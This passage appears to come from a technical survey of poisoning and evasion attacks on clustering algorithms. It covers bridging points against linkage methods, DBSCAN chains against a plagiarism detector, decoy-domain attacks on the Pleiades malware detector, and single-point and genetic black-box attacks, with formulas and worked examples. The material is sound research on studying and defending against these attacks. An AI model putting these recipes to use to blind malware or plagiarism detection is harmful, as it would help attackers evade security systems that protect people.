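The attacker takes the candidate points from the dendrogram, which a clustering service does not return. Someone with the data and the assignments could still find the same links, because the links join the nearest items in different clusters. But they could not tell from the assignments that the service uses single linkage, and without knowing that, they would have no reason to expect a bridge to work. Even an attacker with full knowledge must build a real file that has the feature values the attack produces. This was easy for the features in these experiments but may not be for others.

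### Complete linkage needs a different point

Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their farthest points, so a point in the gap between the clusters does not necessarily bring them closer together.

In the six-item example, the item at 7.5 that defeats single linkage joins the tens under complete linkage, and the original items stay in their old clusters. An item at 6.5 does change the clusters, but for a different reason. It first joins the items at 4 and 5, which makes that group's farthest distance to the zeros 6.5, while its farthest distance to the tens is still 6. The group therefore merges with the tens. The attack works only for positions between 6 and 7, compared with 6 to 9 for single linkage.

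Biggio, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2014) therefore designed a new attack for complete linkage in *Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering*. They found it effective on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits, the same kinds of data as in the 2013 study. Complete linkage is therefore not a safe replacement for single linkage, but an attacker still needs to know which linkage a service uses, not just that it uses hierarchical clustering.

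### Chains of points against DBSCAN

Biggio and colleagues (2013) expected algorithms that use averages or density to resist poisoning better than single linkage. In *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015) showed that using density gives little protection by itself. They attacked AnDarwin, a tool that had clustered apps from a collection of 265,000 and flagged clusters containing apps by more than one author as likely plagiarism. In what they call a confidence attack, the attacker merges unrelated clusters until the tool raises so many false alarms that its operators stop trusting it.

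AnDarwin represents an app as a set of features and compares two apps by their Jaccard similarity, the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two apps are neighbours if their similarity is at least a threshold T. The attacker merges two clusters by adding a chain of artificial apps, called data mines, each just similar enough to the next to be its neighbour.

If the apps at the two ends have equally many features and none in common, the length of the chain follows from T. Suppose each step replaces a share x of the first app's features with features of the last. Neighbours in the chain then have similarity (1 − x)/(1 + x), and setting this equal to T gives x = (1 − T)/(1 + T). The chain takes 1/x steps, so the number of data mines is

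(1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1

The formula gives 8 data mines at T = 0.8 and 18 at T = 0.9. Apps that already share features need fewer. Crussell and Kegelmeyer extend the formula to larger values of minPts in the *Supplementary Material* to *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*. The points in the chain must then lie closer together so that each has enough neighbours to be a core point. For odd values of minPts of 3 or more, they replace T in the formula with T raised to the power 2/(minPts − 1). With minPts = 5 and T = 0.8, the chain needs about 17 data mines, plus at most ten more if the apps at its ends are not yet core points.

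They tested the attack on 273 randomly chosen clusters containing 1,394 apps, merging them in several different orders. A few merges greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. The adjusted Rand index changed much more than AMI, probably because it counts pairs of items, and merging two large clusters creates many new pairs. Studies that report only AMI may therefore understate the harm from this type of attack.

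An analyst can raise T or minPts to make the attack harder, but then AnDarwin misses real plagiarism. Crussell and Kegelmeyer instead propose that the defender deliberately poison some data, train a classifier to recognise data mines by how much they look like outliers, and remove suspicious points before clustering. Training on as few as five simulated merges restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The defence was less stable against many merges when the attacker began with the largest clusters. Crussell and Kegelmeyer also trained and tested the classifier on the same merging order, which a defender would not know in advance.

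The attacker needs T and minPts to space the chain without using extra points, but a chain that is too dense still works. An attacker who knows only that the target is DBSCAN can therefore assume strict settings and use some unnecessary points. If T is 0.8, for example, a chain built for T = 0.9 has ten more points than it needs. The attacker must still know that the algorithm lets clusters grow along chains.

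### Known algorithm, unknown data

All these attackers also know the data, or at least the items they want to connect. *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (Chen, Monrose and colleagues, 2017) varies how much of the defender's data the attacker has, but assumes the attacker always knows the algorithm, its settings and the features. This reverses the usual black-box setting, in which the attacker has the data but doesn't know the algorithm.

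The researchers attacked their own reimplementation of Pleiades, a commercially deployed system that detects infected computers. Some malware tries many automatically generated domain names each day to find its operator's server, and most of those names do not exist. Pleiades builds a graph that links each computer to the nonexistent domains it looked up, then clusters the domains that the same computers query. A classifier then examines the names in each cluster and identifies the malware family. The defender's data came from a telecommunications company and covered an average of 262,000 computers and 1.8 million nonexistent domains a day.

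A minimal-knowledge attacker sees only the infected computers it controls and public information. A moderate-knowledge attacker also has traffic from a university network with 8,782 computers. That traffic shared only 227 nonexistent domains with the company's data. A full-knowledge attacker has the company's data.

In the first attack, noise injection, infected computers also look up decoy domains in the same pattern as the real ones, so the clustering groups the two sets together and the classifier receives a mixture. In the second, the small community attack, the malware uses fewer domains or has fewer computers look up each one. The domains then share too few connections to form a clear cluster, and many end up in a huge catch-all cluster. The table gives the results against spectral clustering, the method in the original Pleiades.

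| Attacker's knowledge of the data | Classifier's probability for the correct family after noise injection | Small community attack |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Median 0%, up to 80% for some clusters | 75% of possible settings work, but the attacker cannot check |
| Moderate | Below 20% for 98.3% of clusters | Settings that work on the university data also work on the real data, but give up more than necessary |
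| Full | Median 10%, at most 10% for 86% of clusters | The attacker can choose the cheapest setting that works |

Noise injection was barely less effective when the attacker knew less. The classifier mislabelled 1 of 267 clusters before the attack and all of them afterwards, at every level of knowledge. The minimal-knowledge version also worked against two other ways of clustering the graph. Accuracy fell from 80% to 2% with community discovery, which looks for densely connected groups, and from 89% to 0.8% with node2vec, which learns a position for each node from random walks. The decoys did not make most infected computers much more conspicuous, because about 91% of those computers already looked up more nonexistent domains than 95% of the network.

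These figures measure damage to the whole detection system, not necessarily to the clustering. The real domains can stay together when the decoys join them, and comparing the original items before and after the attack would then show no change. Retraining the classifier on clusters with decoys restored accuracy to 98% for both community discovery and node2vec. But the retrained classifier handles only the kinds of decoy in its training data, and it usually produced more false positives.

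In the small community attack, having less knowledge hurt the attacker more clearly. Chen and colleagues tested it on ten infected computers that looked up 618 domains. With full knowledge, the attacker could hide from spectral clustering by cutting the list to 380 domains, and all ten computers could still look up all 380. A minimal-knowledge attacker had to guess how much to cut, and either failed about a quarter of the time or gave up more domains than necessary. With node2vec, random guesses succeeded about 71% of the time, but guaranteed success required cutting the list to 40 domains or having only one computer look up each domain. Community discovery resisted the attack because the attacker would have had to break the network of infected machines into isolated pieces.

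The moderate-knowledge attacker benefited from having data from a network smaller than the target, because hiding is harder in a smaller network. Data from a larger one would have made the attack look easier than it was.

The two attacks also need different knowledge of the algorithm. Noise injection requires knowing only that the algorithm groups domains with the same visitors, so it worked against all three methods. The small community attack also requires knowing the algorithm's settings. Spectral clustering first reduces the graph to a chosen number of dimensions, and the usual method of choosing that number gave 35. The attacker would have to cut the list to 380 domains at that setting, but to 60 with 200 dimensions. An attacker who did not know the setting could keep removing domains until the cluster broke up, but would need to see the assignments after each attempt, which the minimal-knowledge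 attacker cannot do.

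## Moving a few boundary points, then only one

Bridges and chains of data mines work only if the attacker knows how the algorithm merges points. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models*, dropped that requirement. Their attacker has the data, submits it to a clustering service and sees the resulting clusters. The attacker then picks two clusters that look easy to confuse, such as handwritten 1s and 4s, and alters a few images from one so that they join the other. Their next attack, presented at the AAAI conference in 2020, alters a single point to make others change clusters with it.

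### One perturbation for several points

The attacker computes the centroid of the target cluster and selects the points of the victim cluster nearest to that centroid, for example 1% of the data. These points should lie close to the boundary if a flat surface can separate the two clusters, as the attack assumes. The attacker applies the same perturbation to all the selected points.

Searching for 64 pixel values at once would be slow, so Chhabra and colleagues work through the features two at a time. For each pair, a genetic algorithm looks for one number ε between 0 and a limit Δ. The attacker adds ε to both features of every selected point, reclusters the data and computes

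fitness = w₁ × (Frobenius distance between old and new clusterings) + w₂ × |Δ − ε|

The first term rewards changes in cluster assignment, and the second rewards a small perturbation. If no point changes cluster, the fitness is zero. Without this rule, the search could settle on ε = 0, which changes no assignments but maximizes the second term. However, until some point switches cluster, every candidate scores zero and the search cannot rank them. Even then, the published pseudocode adds a value to the data before moving on to the next pair.

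A genetic algorithm normally combines good candidates and makes random changes to the result. This pseudocode combines the best candidate with itself, which has no effect, so all the progress comes from the random changes.

In a test on artificial data, the researchers generated 5,000 points in two groups and altered the 50 nearest the other group. After 22 rounds, the search had found ε = 0.488, just under the limit of 0.5, and all 50 points had switched groups. The Frobenius distance was 730.868. By Zheng and Li's formula for two clusters, 2s(n − s), the square of that distance corresponds to exactly 54 points switching. At least four unaltered points had therefore switched too, which the paper does not mention.

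### What the 100% transfer rate means

The main experiment used the UCI handwritten digits, a set of 1,797 images of 8 × 8 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 16. Chhabra and colleagues clustered only the 1s and 4s and altered five images at a time, with five rounds of search for each pair of pixels, or about 160 queries per attack. They attacked k-means, complete linkage, Ward's method and a Gaussian mixture model, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each cluster and returns membership probabilities. All five images switched clusters under each algorithm.

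They then tested whether the attacks transfer between algorithms. For each of the four algorithms, they made 25 altered images that fooled it and ran the other three on them. Every algorithm gave every altered image a different label from its original, so all 16 cells in the results table are 100%. The four cells where the source and target are the same algorithm are uninformative, because the researchers kept only images that fooled the source. The other 12 cells are informative, but they all come from one pair of digits.

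The limit on the perturbation was 40, or 2.5 times the range of a pixel. Adding 40 to all 64 pixels would move an image a distance of 320, while two legitimate images can be at most 128 apart. The paper doesn't report the size of the actual changes. If they were near the limit, the altered images would be closer to one another than to any real digit, and almost any algorithm set to find two clusters would separate them from the originals. That would count as a success in the test, even though the altered 4s had not become easy to confuse with 1s.

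Chhabra and colleagues say the transfer test measures the worst case, and they expect lower rates under a more realistic limit. They also report no good results against spectral clustering. The experiment therefore shows that very large changes transfer among four algorithms, but it gives little support to the paper's broader conclusion that an attacker need not worry about which algorithm is the target.

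The search method may be part of the reason the attack needs large changes. It can only brighten pixels, but turning a 4 into something like a 1 also requires darkening some. The fitness function also penalises each pair of pixels separately, so it doesn't limit the total change to an image.

### Choosing the single point

In the AAAI attack the perturbation can differ for each feature and can be positive or negative. The attacker again computes the centroid of the target cluster, c₂, but alters only the nearest point of the victim cluster. The problem is then to

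minimise −‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖ over ε, with |εⱼ| ≤ Δⱼ for every feature j

where Y is the original clustering and Y′ is the clustering after the attacker adds ε to the chosen point.

Chhabra and colleagues choose this point because they take it to be nearest the boundary, but it isn't always. Suppose k-means has centres at (0, 0) and (10, 0), so the boundary is the vertical line through 5. A victim point at (4, 0) is 6 from the target centre and 1 from the boundary. Another at (4.9, 8) is about 9.5 from the target centre but only 0.1 from the boundary. The rule picks the first because it is closer to the target centre. The rule is still reasonable for an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm, since it requires only the data and the cluster assignments.

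The objective counts a point that moves from the target cluster to the victim cluster just as much as one that moves in the direction the attacker wants. It also takes very few values. With the 363 images of 1s and 4s, it is 0 if no image switches clusters, −26.9 if one does and −38 if two do.

### Searching with a model of the objective

Because each query is expensive, the attacker wants to learn as much as possible from it. Chhabra and colleagues used a tool that Knysh and Korkolis (2016), in *blackbox*, had written for engineering simulations that can take hours per run. The tool fits a smooth surface to the results so far and uses it to decide what to try next. It works as follows:

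1. It rescales every variable to run from 0 to 1. For the attack, the variables are the changes to each feature.
2. It chooses a first batch of trial points by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's range into as many slices as there are points and puts exactly one point in each slice. It then swaps coordinates at random and keeps the swaps that spread the points out more evenly.
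3. It runs the function at each trial point, rescales the results, and caps the worst ones so that they don't distort the fit.
4. It fits a surface through all the results.
5. It finds the lowest point on the surface that is at least a distance r from every point already tried, runs the function there, and fits the surface again.

The surface is a sum of radial basis functions, which depend only on the distance from a given point, plus a linear part:

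s(x) = Σ λᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖³ + b·x + a

Here the xᵢ are the points already tried, and the tool chooses the coefficients so that the surface passes through every result. The minimum distance r comes from CORS (constrained optimisation using response surfaces). Without a minimum distance, the search could keep returning to the same small dip. The tool starts with a large r to force exploration, then shrinks it so that the last trials refine the best region.

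Chhabra and colleagues had also tried a genetic algorithm and simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some bad steps early on and fewer later. They write that the fitted surface gave much better results on several datasets and depended less on parameter settings, but they give no figures for this comparison. Cinà and colleagues later matched or exceeded most of the attack's counts with a genetic search.

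The tool may also be poorly suited to this problem. Knysh and Korkolis demonstrate it on continuous functions of two variables, using 15 to 30 trials. The linear part of the surface has one coefficient per variable plus a constant, so a unique fit needs at least 65 trials for a 64-pixel image and 785 for a 784-pixel image.

The shrinking distance also behaves differently with many variables. The tool sets

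r = (ρ / (N v))^(1/d)

where N is the number of points tried, d is the number of variables, v is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and ρ is a density that falls to zero over the search. With two variables, cutting ρ to a hundredth cuts r by 90%. With 64 variables it cuts r by only 7%. On the published schedule, the search would keep exploring widely until almost its last trial and hardly refine anything.

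Chhabra and colleagues modified the code to handle many variables, but they don't explain how or report the number of queries. They list a search with proven convergence as future work. The existing proof for CORS covers continuous functions, but this objective changes only in jumps.

### Keeping the point from looking like an outlier

A defender who removes outliers before clustering would stop an attack that sends one point far from the rest. Chhabra and colleagues therefore choose the limits Δ so that the altered point passes a test based on Mahalanobis depth, a standard measure of how central a point is:

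D(x) = 1 / (1 + (x − x̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̄))

where x̄ is the mean of the data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. With one feature, the depth is 1/(1 + z²) for a point z standard deviations from the mean. It is 1 at the mean, 0.5 at one standard deviation and 0.1 at three.

This does not work for data in two clusters, because a point in the empty space halfway between them can lie at the overall mean and get the maximum depth. The researchers instead compute the depth relative to each cluster separately and add the results. Image data raises another difficulty. With more pixels than images, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the depth can't be computed. They therefore compute the summed depth for each pixel on its own and give the image the lowest value among its pixels. The altered image passes if at least a tenth of the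 images in the dataset score lower. (At one point the text describes a small value as the safe one, but the definition and the rule both require a large one.)

The test is lenient. In one experiment on MNIST digits, the altered image scored 0.067, which means that some pixel is at least 3.7 standard deviations from the mean of each cluster. Yet 49% of the dataset scored even lower, probably because pixels near the edge are almost always black, so a stray bit of ink there is many standard deviations from the mean. An attacker can exploit this by making equally extreme changes elsewhere in the image.

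The test also ignores the valid range of pixel values. If a pixel has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100 in both clusters, a value of 400 gives a summed depth of 0.2, which is well above 0.067. But MNIST pixel values only go up to 255, and Cinà and colleagues found that the altered images contained impossible values, so a defender could reject such images without any statistics. Because the test treats each pixel separately, it also misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

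Cinà and colleagues found the limits in the attack's source code. These limits allowed each pixel to change by 59% to 74% of its range on the UCI digits and by 58% to 63% on MNIST. Chhabra and colleagues conclude that the altered points cannot be outliers, but they did not test this with an outlier detector.

### How many points switched

The researchers attacked Ward's method on pairs of digits and k-means on two tables of measurements. One table describes wheat kernels by seven geometric properties, such as area and length, and the other describes hand postures by the positions of three markers on a glove.

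| Algorithm | Data | Victim → target | Cluster sizes | Points that switched | Share of data with lower depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | UCI digits | 4 → 1 | 181, 182 | 24 | 10% |
| Ward | UCI digits | 9 → 8 | 164, 190 | 21 | 28.5% |
| Ward | MNIST | 4 → 1 | 192, 208 | 11 | 49% |
| Ward | MNIST | 3 → 2 | 176, 224 | 2 | 82.8% |
| k-means | Wheat kernels | Rosa → Kama | 79, 61 | 2 | 28% |
| k-means | Hand postures | Grab → Point1 | 209, 191 | 5 | 27% |

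The counts include the altered point, so the number of spill-over samples is one less than the count in each row. In the best case for the attacker, altering one image moved 23 others, and 13% of the victim cluster switched. In each of the two worst cases, it moved one other point.

Ward's method has no randomness, so random starts cannot explain its counts. They could explain the k-means counts, since the paper mentions no repeated runs. But when Cinà and colleagues attacked the same data with their own search and several noise limits, they got 2 and 5 again every time.

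The paper calls all these points "misclustered", but some of the k-means points may have been in the wrong cluster before the attack. The wheat data had 70 kernels of each variety, and k-means put 79 in the Rosa cluster, so at least nine of those were Kama. The attack moved kernels from the Rosa cluster to the Kama cluster. Likewise, there were 200 examples of each hand posture, and the attack moved points out of the cluster of 209, which had at least nine points of the wrong posture. The points closest to the target cluster are the most likely to have been misplaced originally, so the spill-over may have corrected some of the algorithm's errors. The paper does not give the true classes of the points that switched.

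### Why moving one point can shift another

Chhabra and colleagues prove a theorem about k-means that explains how spill-over can happen. Let the victim cluster have n₁ points and centre c₁, and suppose the attacker moves one of its points, x, exactly onto the target centre c₂. At that position x is not an outlier, and c₂ stays where it was, because adding a point at the mean doesn't change the mean. But the victim cluster has lost x, so its centre moves to c₁′, where

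c₁ − c₁′ = (x − c₁) / (n₁ − 1)

The centre c₁ moves away from where x used to be. If x was on the side facing the target cluster, c₁ moves away from the target, and the boundary, which lies halfway between the centres, moves the same way. A point y that was just inside the victim cluster may now be closer to c₂.

To find out which points can switch, write v for the shift c₁ − c₁′. Expanding the squared distance from y to the new centre gives

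‖y − c₁′‖² = ‖y − c₁‖² + ‖v‖² + 2 v·(y − c₁)

so y is now closer to the target centre if

‖y − c₂‖² − ‖y − c₁‖² < ‖v‖² + 2 v·(y − c₁)

The left side measures how far inside the victim cluster y was and is zero on the boundary. The right side is small because v contains the factor 1/(n₁ − 1), so only points in a thin band along the boundary satisfy the condition.

If x was near the boundary and on the line between the centres, which are a distance L apart, c₁ moves by about L/(2(n₁ − 1)). The boundary moves half as far, and this distance is the band's width. It is L/312 for the wheat data and L/832 for the hand postures. A larger cluster has a thinner band but more points, so if the victim cluster's points were spread evenly over a width of L, the band would contain a quarter of a point on average, whatever the cluster's size.

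The theorem states only that a spill-over point *may* exist, because the dataset might not have a point in the band. The proof shows that if y does lie there, the old grouping cannot remain. On an artificial example with two bell-shaped clusters, the attack produced one spill-over sample, which had the position relative to x that the proof requires.

The attacker can also shift the boundary further by placing x just past it instead of at the target centre. In that position, x pulls the target centre towards the victim cluster, and with clusters of equal size the boundary moves about twice as far. In the six-point example, moving the item at 4 to 10 leaves the item at 5 in its original cluster, whereas moving it to 6 makes the item at 5 switch too. The search can find such positions, which may be why the attack moved more points than the theorem would suggest. Each point that switches also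 shifts both centres again, which can make more points switch, and the theorem does not count these.

### When the attacker knows the distance measure only roughly

A second theorem concerns an attacker whose distance measure d′ differs from the service's measure d by at most ζ for any pair of points. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, a point y that spills over under d′ also spills over under d, but the proof does not establish this.

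Let c̄₁ and c̄₂ be the service's centres after the attack. The point y has spilled over if it is closer to c̄₂, which means that d(y, c̄₂) − d(y, c̄₁) is negative. Chhabra and colleagues derive

d(y, c̄₂) − d(y, c̄₁) > −γ − 2ζ

where γ is a sum of distances between various centres and is never negative. They point out that the right side is negative and conclude that the left side is negative for a range of points. But a quantity greater than −3 can perfectly well be 5. The inequality rules out very negative values and leaves positive ones open, so it places no point in the target cluster.

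The problem starts with the proof's first step, which uses only the fact that y was closer to the victim centre before the attack, and this is true of every point in the victim cluster, including those that never switch. The proof doesn't use the assumption that y spilled over under d′. It also assumes that the attacker can use queries to find the point closest to the service's centre, although the service returns only assignments.

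A sound version of the theorem is possible. Suppose that after the attack, y is closer to the target centre than to the victim centre by a margin m under the attacker's measure. The triangle inequality then shows that y also switches under the true measure if

m > 2ζ + (the distances between the attacker's centres and the service's centres)

This condition is sensible but very hard to meet. If y switches directly because the victim centre moved, m can be at most the length of that move, which is the distance from x to c₁ divided by n₁ − 1. Even if the centres agree perfectly, ζ must be less than half of that. The attacker must therefore know every distance to within 0.64% of the distance from x to c₁ for the wheat data, and to within 0.24% for the hand postures. An attacker with a rougher measure might still succeed, but this argument would not guarantee it.

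The attack hardly needs the theorem. It uses distances only to choose which point to alter, then queries the real algorithm, which applies its own measure. The experiments used scikit-learn's k-means and Ward's method, which work with Euclidean distance, and the attack chose its point with the same distance. There is therefore little evidence for the paper's claim that the attack succeeded with an unknown metric.

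### Why Ward's method lost more points

In three of the four experiments on Ward's method, the attack moved between 11 and 24 points, compared with 2 and 5 for k-means. The first theorem cannot explain the larger numbers because it depends on k-means assigning every point to the nearest centre. Chhabra and colleagues leave a theory for Ward's method to future work.

Ward's method works on the same squared error as k-means, as *Weighted Clustering* (2011) notes. But k-means can reassign each point separately until it stops, while Ward's method never undoes a merge. Once some points have merged into a branch, they stay together, and the whole branch later joins one side or the other. Merging clusters A and B adds

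|A| |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖c_A − c_B‖²

to the squared error, where |A| and |B| are the numbers of points and c_A and c_B are the centres.

Suppose there are ten items at 0, ten at 10, and three in the middle at 4.8, 4.8 and 5.1. Ward's method merges the three middle items first. Joining them to the zeros would then add 55.4 to the error and joining them to the tens would add 60.0, so they join the zeros. If the attacker moves the item at 5.1 to 5.7, the two increases swap and all three items join the tens. k-means gives the same two clusters on the original data, but on the altered data its best solution moves only the altered item to the tens, with an error of 55.2 compared with 55.9 if all three move. The same perturbation therefore produces two spill-over samples under Ward's method and none under k-means.

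If the 4s in the UCI digits included a branch of 24 images that was almost as close to the 1s as to the other 4s, altering one image in it could move the whole branch into the cluster of 1s. The later runs by Cinà and colleagues fit this explanation, since they also switched 24 and 21 images on the two UCI pairs at every noise limit they tried. If the switched images lay in a band along the boundary instead, more would probably switch as the limit rose. But the counts also stayed constant for k-means, which doesn't build branches, so they are weak evidence for this explanation. The dendrograms would settle the question, but neither paper shows them.

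*Average Sensitivity of Hierarchical k-Median Clustering* (2025) shows that deleting one random point can greatly change the result of single-linkage hierarchical clustering. When n points are spaced almost evenly along a line and divided into two clusters, the deletion changes the clusters by about n/2 points on average, because it changes the order of the merges. The effect can be much smaller when the data has a strong cluster structure. Neither this result nor the proofs about linkage methods by Ackerman and colleagues directly covers Ward's method.

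The experiments can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. Chhabra and colleagues ran Ward's method only on images, with 64 or 784 features, and k-means only on tables with seven or nine. An attacker who can change 64 values has more ways to disturb a clustering than one who can change seven. The noise limits also differed. On the MNIST 3s and 2s, Ward's method lost only two points, the same number as k-means lost on the wheat data.

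## Altering many points within a budget: the problem and the genetic search

An attacker who alters a single point relies on other points switching clusters as a result. In half of the experiments by Chhabra and colleagues, at most four others did so. Cinà and colleagues let the attacker alter any number of points within a budget, each by its own perturbation. The budget sets which points may change and the largest change to any of their feature values. The attacker incurs a small penalty for using more of it.

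### The constrained problem

The data is a matrix X with n rows, one per item, and d columns, one per feature. The clustering algorithm is a function f that takes such a matrix and returns n cluster labels. Each query gives the attacker the labels for one matrix.

The attacker adds to X a perturbation ε, a matrix of the same size, subject to two limits. First, the attacker controls only a set T of rows, so every other row of ε is zero and at most |T| × d entries can change. Second, no entry of ε may exceed the maximum power δ in absolute value.

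Let φ be a measure of similarity between two clusterings, for which Cinà and colleagues use AMI. The basic problem is to

minimise φ(f(X), f(X + ε)) over ε, with |εᵢⱼ| ≤ δ for every entry, and εᵢⱼ = 0 for every row i outside T

This objective rewards any change to the clustering, regardless of which clusters are the victim and the target. The attacker takes those clusters into account when choosing T. In their main experiments, Cinà and colleagues filled T with a fixed share of the victim cluster's points, those nearest to the target cluster's centroid. To move points out of several victim clusters, they ran the whole attack once for each.

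The limits apply only to the changes, so an attacker altering image data must also keep the resulting values, X + ε, within the valid pixel range, as Cinà and colleagues did in their experiments.

### A penalty on power and effort

Many perturbations within the limits do the same damage, and an attacker who wants to avoid notice prefers a small one. A common solution is to add a multiple of some norm of ε to the objective. For p ≥ 1, the norm ‖ε‖ₚ is the p-th root of the sum of all |εᵢⱼ|ᵖ, so p = 1 gives the total change and p = 2 the ordinary Euclidean length. Two further quantities are ‖ε‖₀, the number of entries that are not zero, and ‖ε‖∞, the largest absolute value among them. These last two are the effort and the power that the attacker actually uses, and Cinà and colleagues multiply them:

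minimise φ(f(X), f(X + ε)) + λ × ‖ε‖₀ × ‖ε‖∞

subject to the same limits as before, where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Their Lemma 1 justifies using this product in place of other norms. For 1 ≤ p ≤ q < ∞, it states that

‖ε‖ₚ ≤ ‖ε‖₀ × ‖ε‖_q

The penalty uses q = ∞, which the lemma as stated leaves out, but a short argument covers it. If ε has m non-zero entries and their largest absolute value is a, the sum of all |εᵢⱼ|ᵖ is at most m × aᵖ. The p-th root of this sum, which is the p-norm of ε, is at most m^(1/p) × a, and so at most m × a. A perturbation with a small penalty is therefore small under all these norms.

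The converse does not hold, because the product can be far larger than the norm it stands in for. If all 62,720 pixels of 80 FashionMNIST images change by 0.2, the product is 12,544, while the Euclidean length is about 50. The penalty can even be lower for the larger of two perturbations. Suppose one changes a single pixel by 1 and 99 others by 0.01, and another changes 100 pixels by 0.9 each. The first has a total change of 1.99 and a penalty of 100 before weighting, while the second has a total change of 90 and a penalty of 90. Once one entry is large, keeping the other non-zero entries small does not lower the penalty.

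In practice, the penalty rarely affects the search except to break ties. Cinà and colleagues set λ to 1/(255 × n × d). For pixels between 0 and 255, the penalty is then the share of all entries that changed, multiplied by the largest change as a share of the pixel range. Altering one image among 400 adds a penalty of at most 1/400, or 0.0025. If the 400 images form two equal clusters, the first image to switch clusters lowers AMI by about 0.023, nine times as much. On FashionMNIST, the limits δ ran from 0.05 to 1, which suggests that the pixels ran from 0 to 1. The penalty would then be 255 times smaller still.

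### One query per generation

A genetic algorithm usually keeps a large population of candidate solutions and replaces it every generation, and each new member requires a query. With 50 members, 110 queries would be enough for about two generations.

Cinà and colleagues start with a population of one and add one member per generation, so each generation costs one query. Write L(ε) for the objective including the penalty, where lower is better. After scoring a random first perturbation, the attacker repeats these steps:

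1. **Choice.** Pick one member of the population at random, with probability proportional to exp(−L). This rule, known as softmax, favours low scores but gives every member a chance.
2. **Crossover.** Start from the newest member. With probability 0.85, mix it with the chosen one, replacing each entry by the chosen member's entry, again with probability 0.85. Otherwise leave the newest member as it is.
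3. **Mutation.** For each entry in the controlled rows, with probability 0.05, add a random number between −δ and δ. Clip any entry that now lies outside the limits back to −δ or δ.
4. **Zero-mutation.** Reset each entry to zero with probability 0.001, which reduces the effort.
5. **Query.** Submit X + ε, compute L from the returned labels, and add the new perturbation to the population, however bad its score.

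After a fixed number of generations (110 in the main experiments), the attacker uses the member with the lowest score. The population never shrinks, although Cinà and colleagues suggest that an attacker short of memory could delete the worst members.

### A generation worked by hand

Suppose a dataset has six items with two features each: A and B at (0, 0), C and D at (4.5, 4.5), and E and F at (10, 10). Exact k-means with two clusters returns {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}. The attacker controls C and D and may change each of their four feature values by up to 1. For the perturbations used here, C and D both join E and F if the four changes add up to more than 2, and otherwise neither does. The switch lowers AMI from 1 to 0.09. The values span a range of 10 and the matrix has 12 entries, so λ = 1/120 has the same role here as λ does in the paper.

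Suppose the attacker has made two queries. The first perturbation caused the switch, and its score is 0.09 plus a penalty of 4 × 0.8 / 120, or 0.117 in total. The second did not, and its score is 1 plus a penalty of 4 × 0.6 / 120, or 1.02. The softmax rule has a 71% chance of picking the first, and in this example it does.

| Step | Changes to C | Changes to D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest member (second query) | 0.1, −0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8 |
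| Chosen member (first query) | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 | 2.3 |
| After crossover | 0.8, −0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.5 |
| After mutation and clipping | 0.8, −0.3 | 1.0, 0.6 | 2.1 |
| After zero-mutation | 0.8, 0 | 1.0, 0.6 | 2.4 |

Crossover takes three entries from the chosen member and keeps −0.3 from the newest. Mutation happens to alter one entry, the first change to D, by adding 0.9. This gives 1.3, which exceeds the limit, so clipping reduces it to 1. Zero-mutation then sets the −0.3 to 0, because that entry had been moving C in the wrong direction.

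The attacker submits the altered matrix, with C at (5.3, 4.5) and D at (5.5, 5.1), and gets back the clusters {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. AMI is again 0.09, and the penalty is 3 × 1 / 120, so the score is 0.115, the best so far by 0.002. The new perturbation's largest change is 1, compared with 0.8 for the first one, but it alters three entries instead of four.

### How strongly the search favours good candidates

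The search only mildly favors good candidates. Because AMI runs from about 0 to 1, exp(−L) for the best possible perturbation is only about 2.7 times its value for one that leaves the clustering unchanged. If one member out of 110 had reduced AMI to 0 and the rest had left the clustering unchanged, the choice step would pick that member 2.4% of the time and each of the others 0.9% of the time. The newest member is also always a parent, even after a failure.

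Measuring similarity by the Frobenius distance instead would make the choice favor the better candidate much more strongly. When one of 1,600 images switches between two clusters, this distance rises from 0 to about 57. If the softmax rule used the distance with its sign reversed, that difference would make the better candidate about 10²⁴ times as likely to be chosen. Yet Cinà and colleagues got similar results with both measures. Unless they rescaled the distance first, the choice step probably contributes little to the attack's success.

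Zero-mutation is also weak at the standard settings. In each generation, a zero entry has a 5% chance of changing, while a non-zero entry has a 0.1% chance of being reset to zero. The basic search therefore settles at about 98% non-zero entries, close to the maximum effort. An attacker who wants to alter few entries has to raise the reset rate. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning* (Cinà, 2023), a doctoral thesis that restates the method, reports that this reduces the number of changed pixels.

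### Pushing points towards the target cluster

The search converges slowly because it produces one new candidate per generation, so Cinà and colleagues add a shortcut adapted from a gradient-based attack on classifiers. In place of the gradient, they use the two cluster centroids to decide whether to increase or decrease each feature.

For feature j, let cⱼᵗ be the average over the rows that the service assigned to the target cluster and cⱼᵛ the average over those in the victim cluster. The direction is

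ψⱼ = sign(cⱼᵗ − cⱼᵛ)

which is 1 if the feature is higher in the target cluster, −1 if it is lower and 0 if the two averages are equal. The search then generates only amounts between 0 and δ and multiplies each by its ψⱼ. Only the random start and the mutation step need to change. A corner pixel that is black in every image has ψⱼ = 0, so the attack leaves it alone.

In the worked example, both features are higher in the target cluster, so all four changes must be positive. With this restriction, the chance that a uniformly drawn first perturbation moves both C and D rises from 1 in 24 to 1 in 2.

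The advantage grows with the number of features, because random increases and decreases mostly cancel out. Suppose two clusters of images differ by the same amount in each of 784 pixels. A random perturbation that can raise or lower each pixel moves an image towards or away from the target by a typical distance of 0.58δ. With the shortcut, the average movement is 14δ, always towards the target. Real clusters differ more in some pixels than in others, which reduces the advantage, but the directed search still begins much closer to the boundary.

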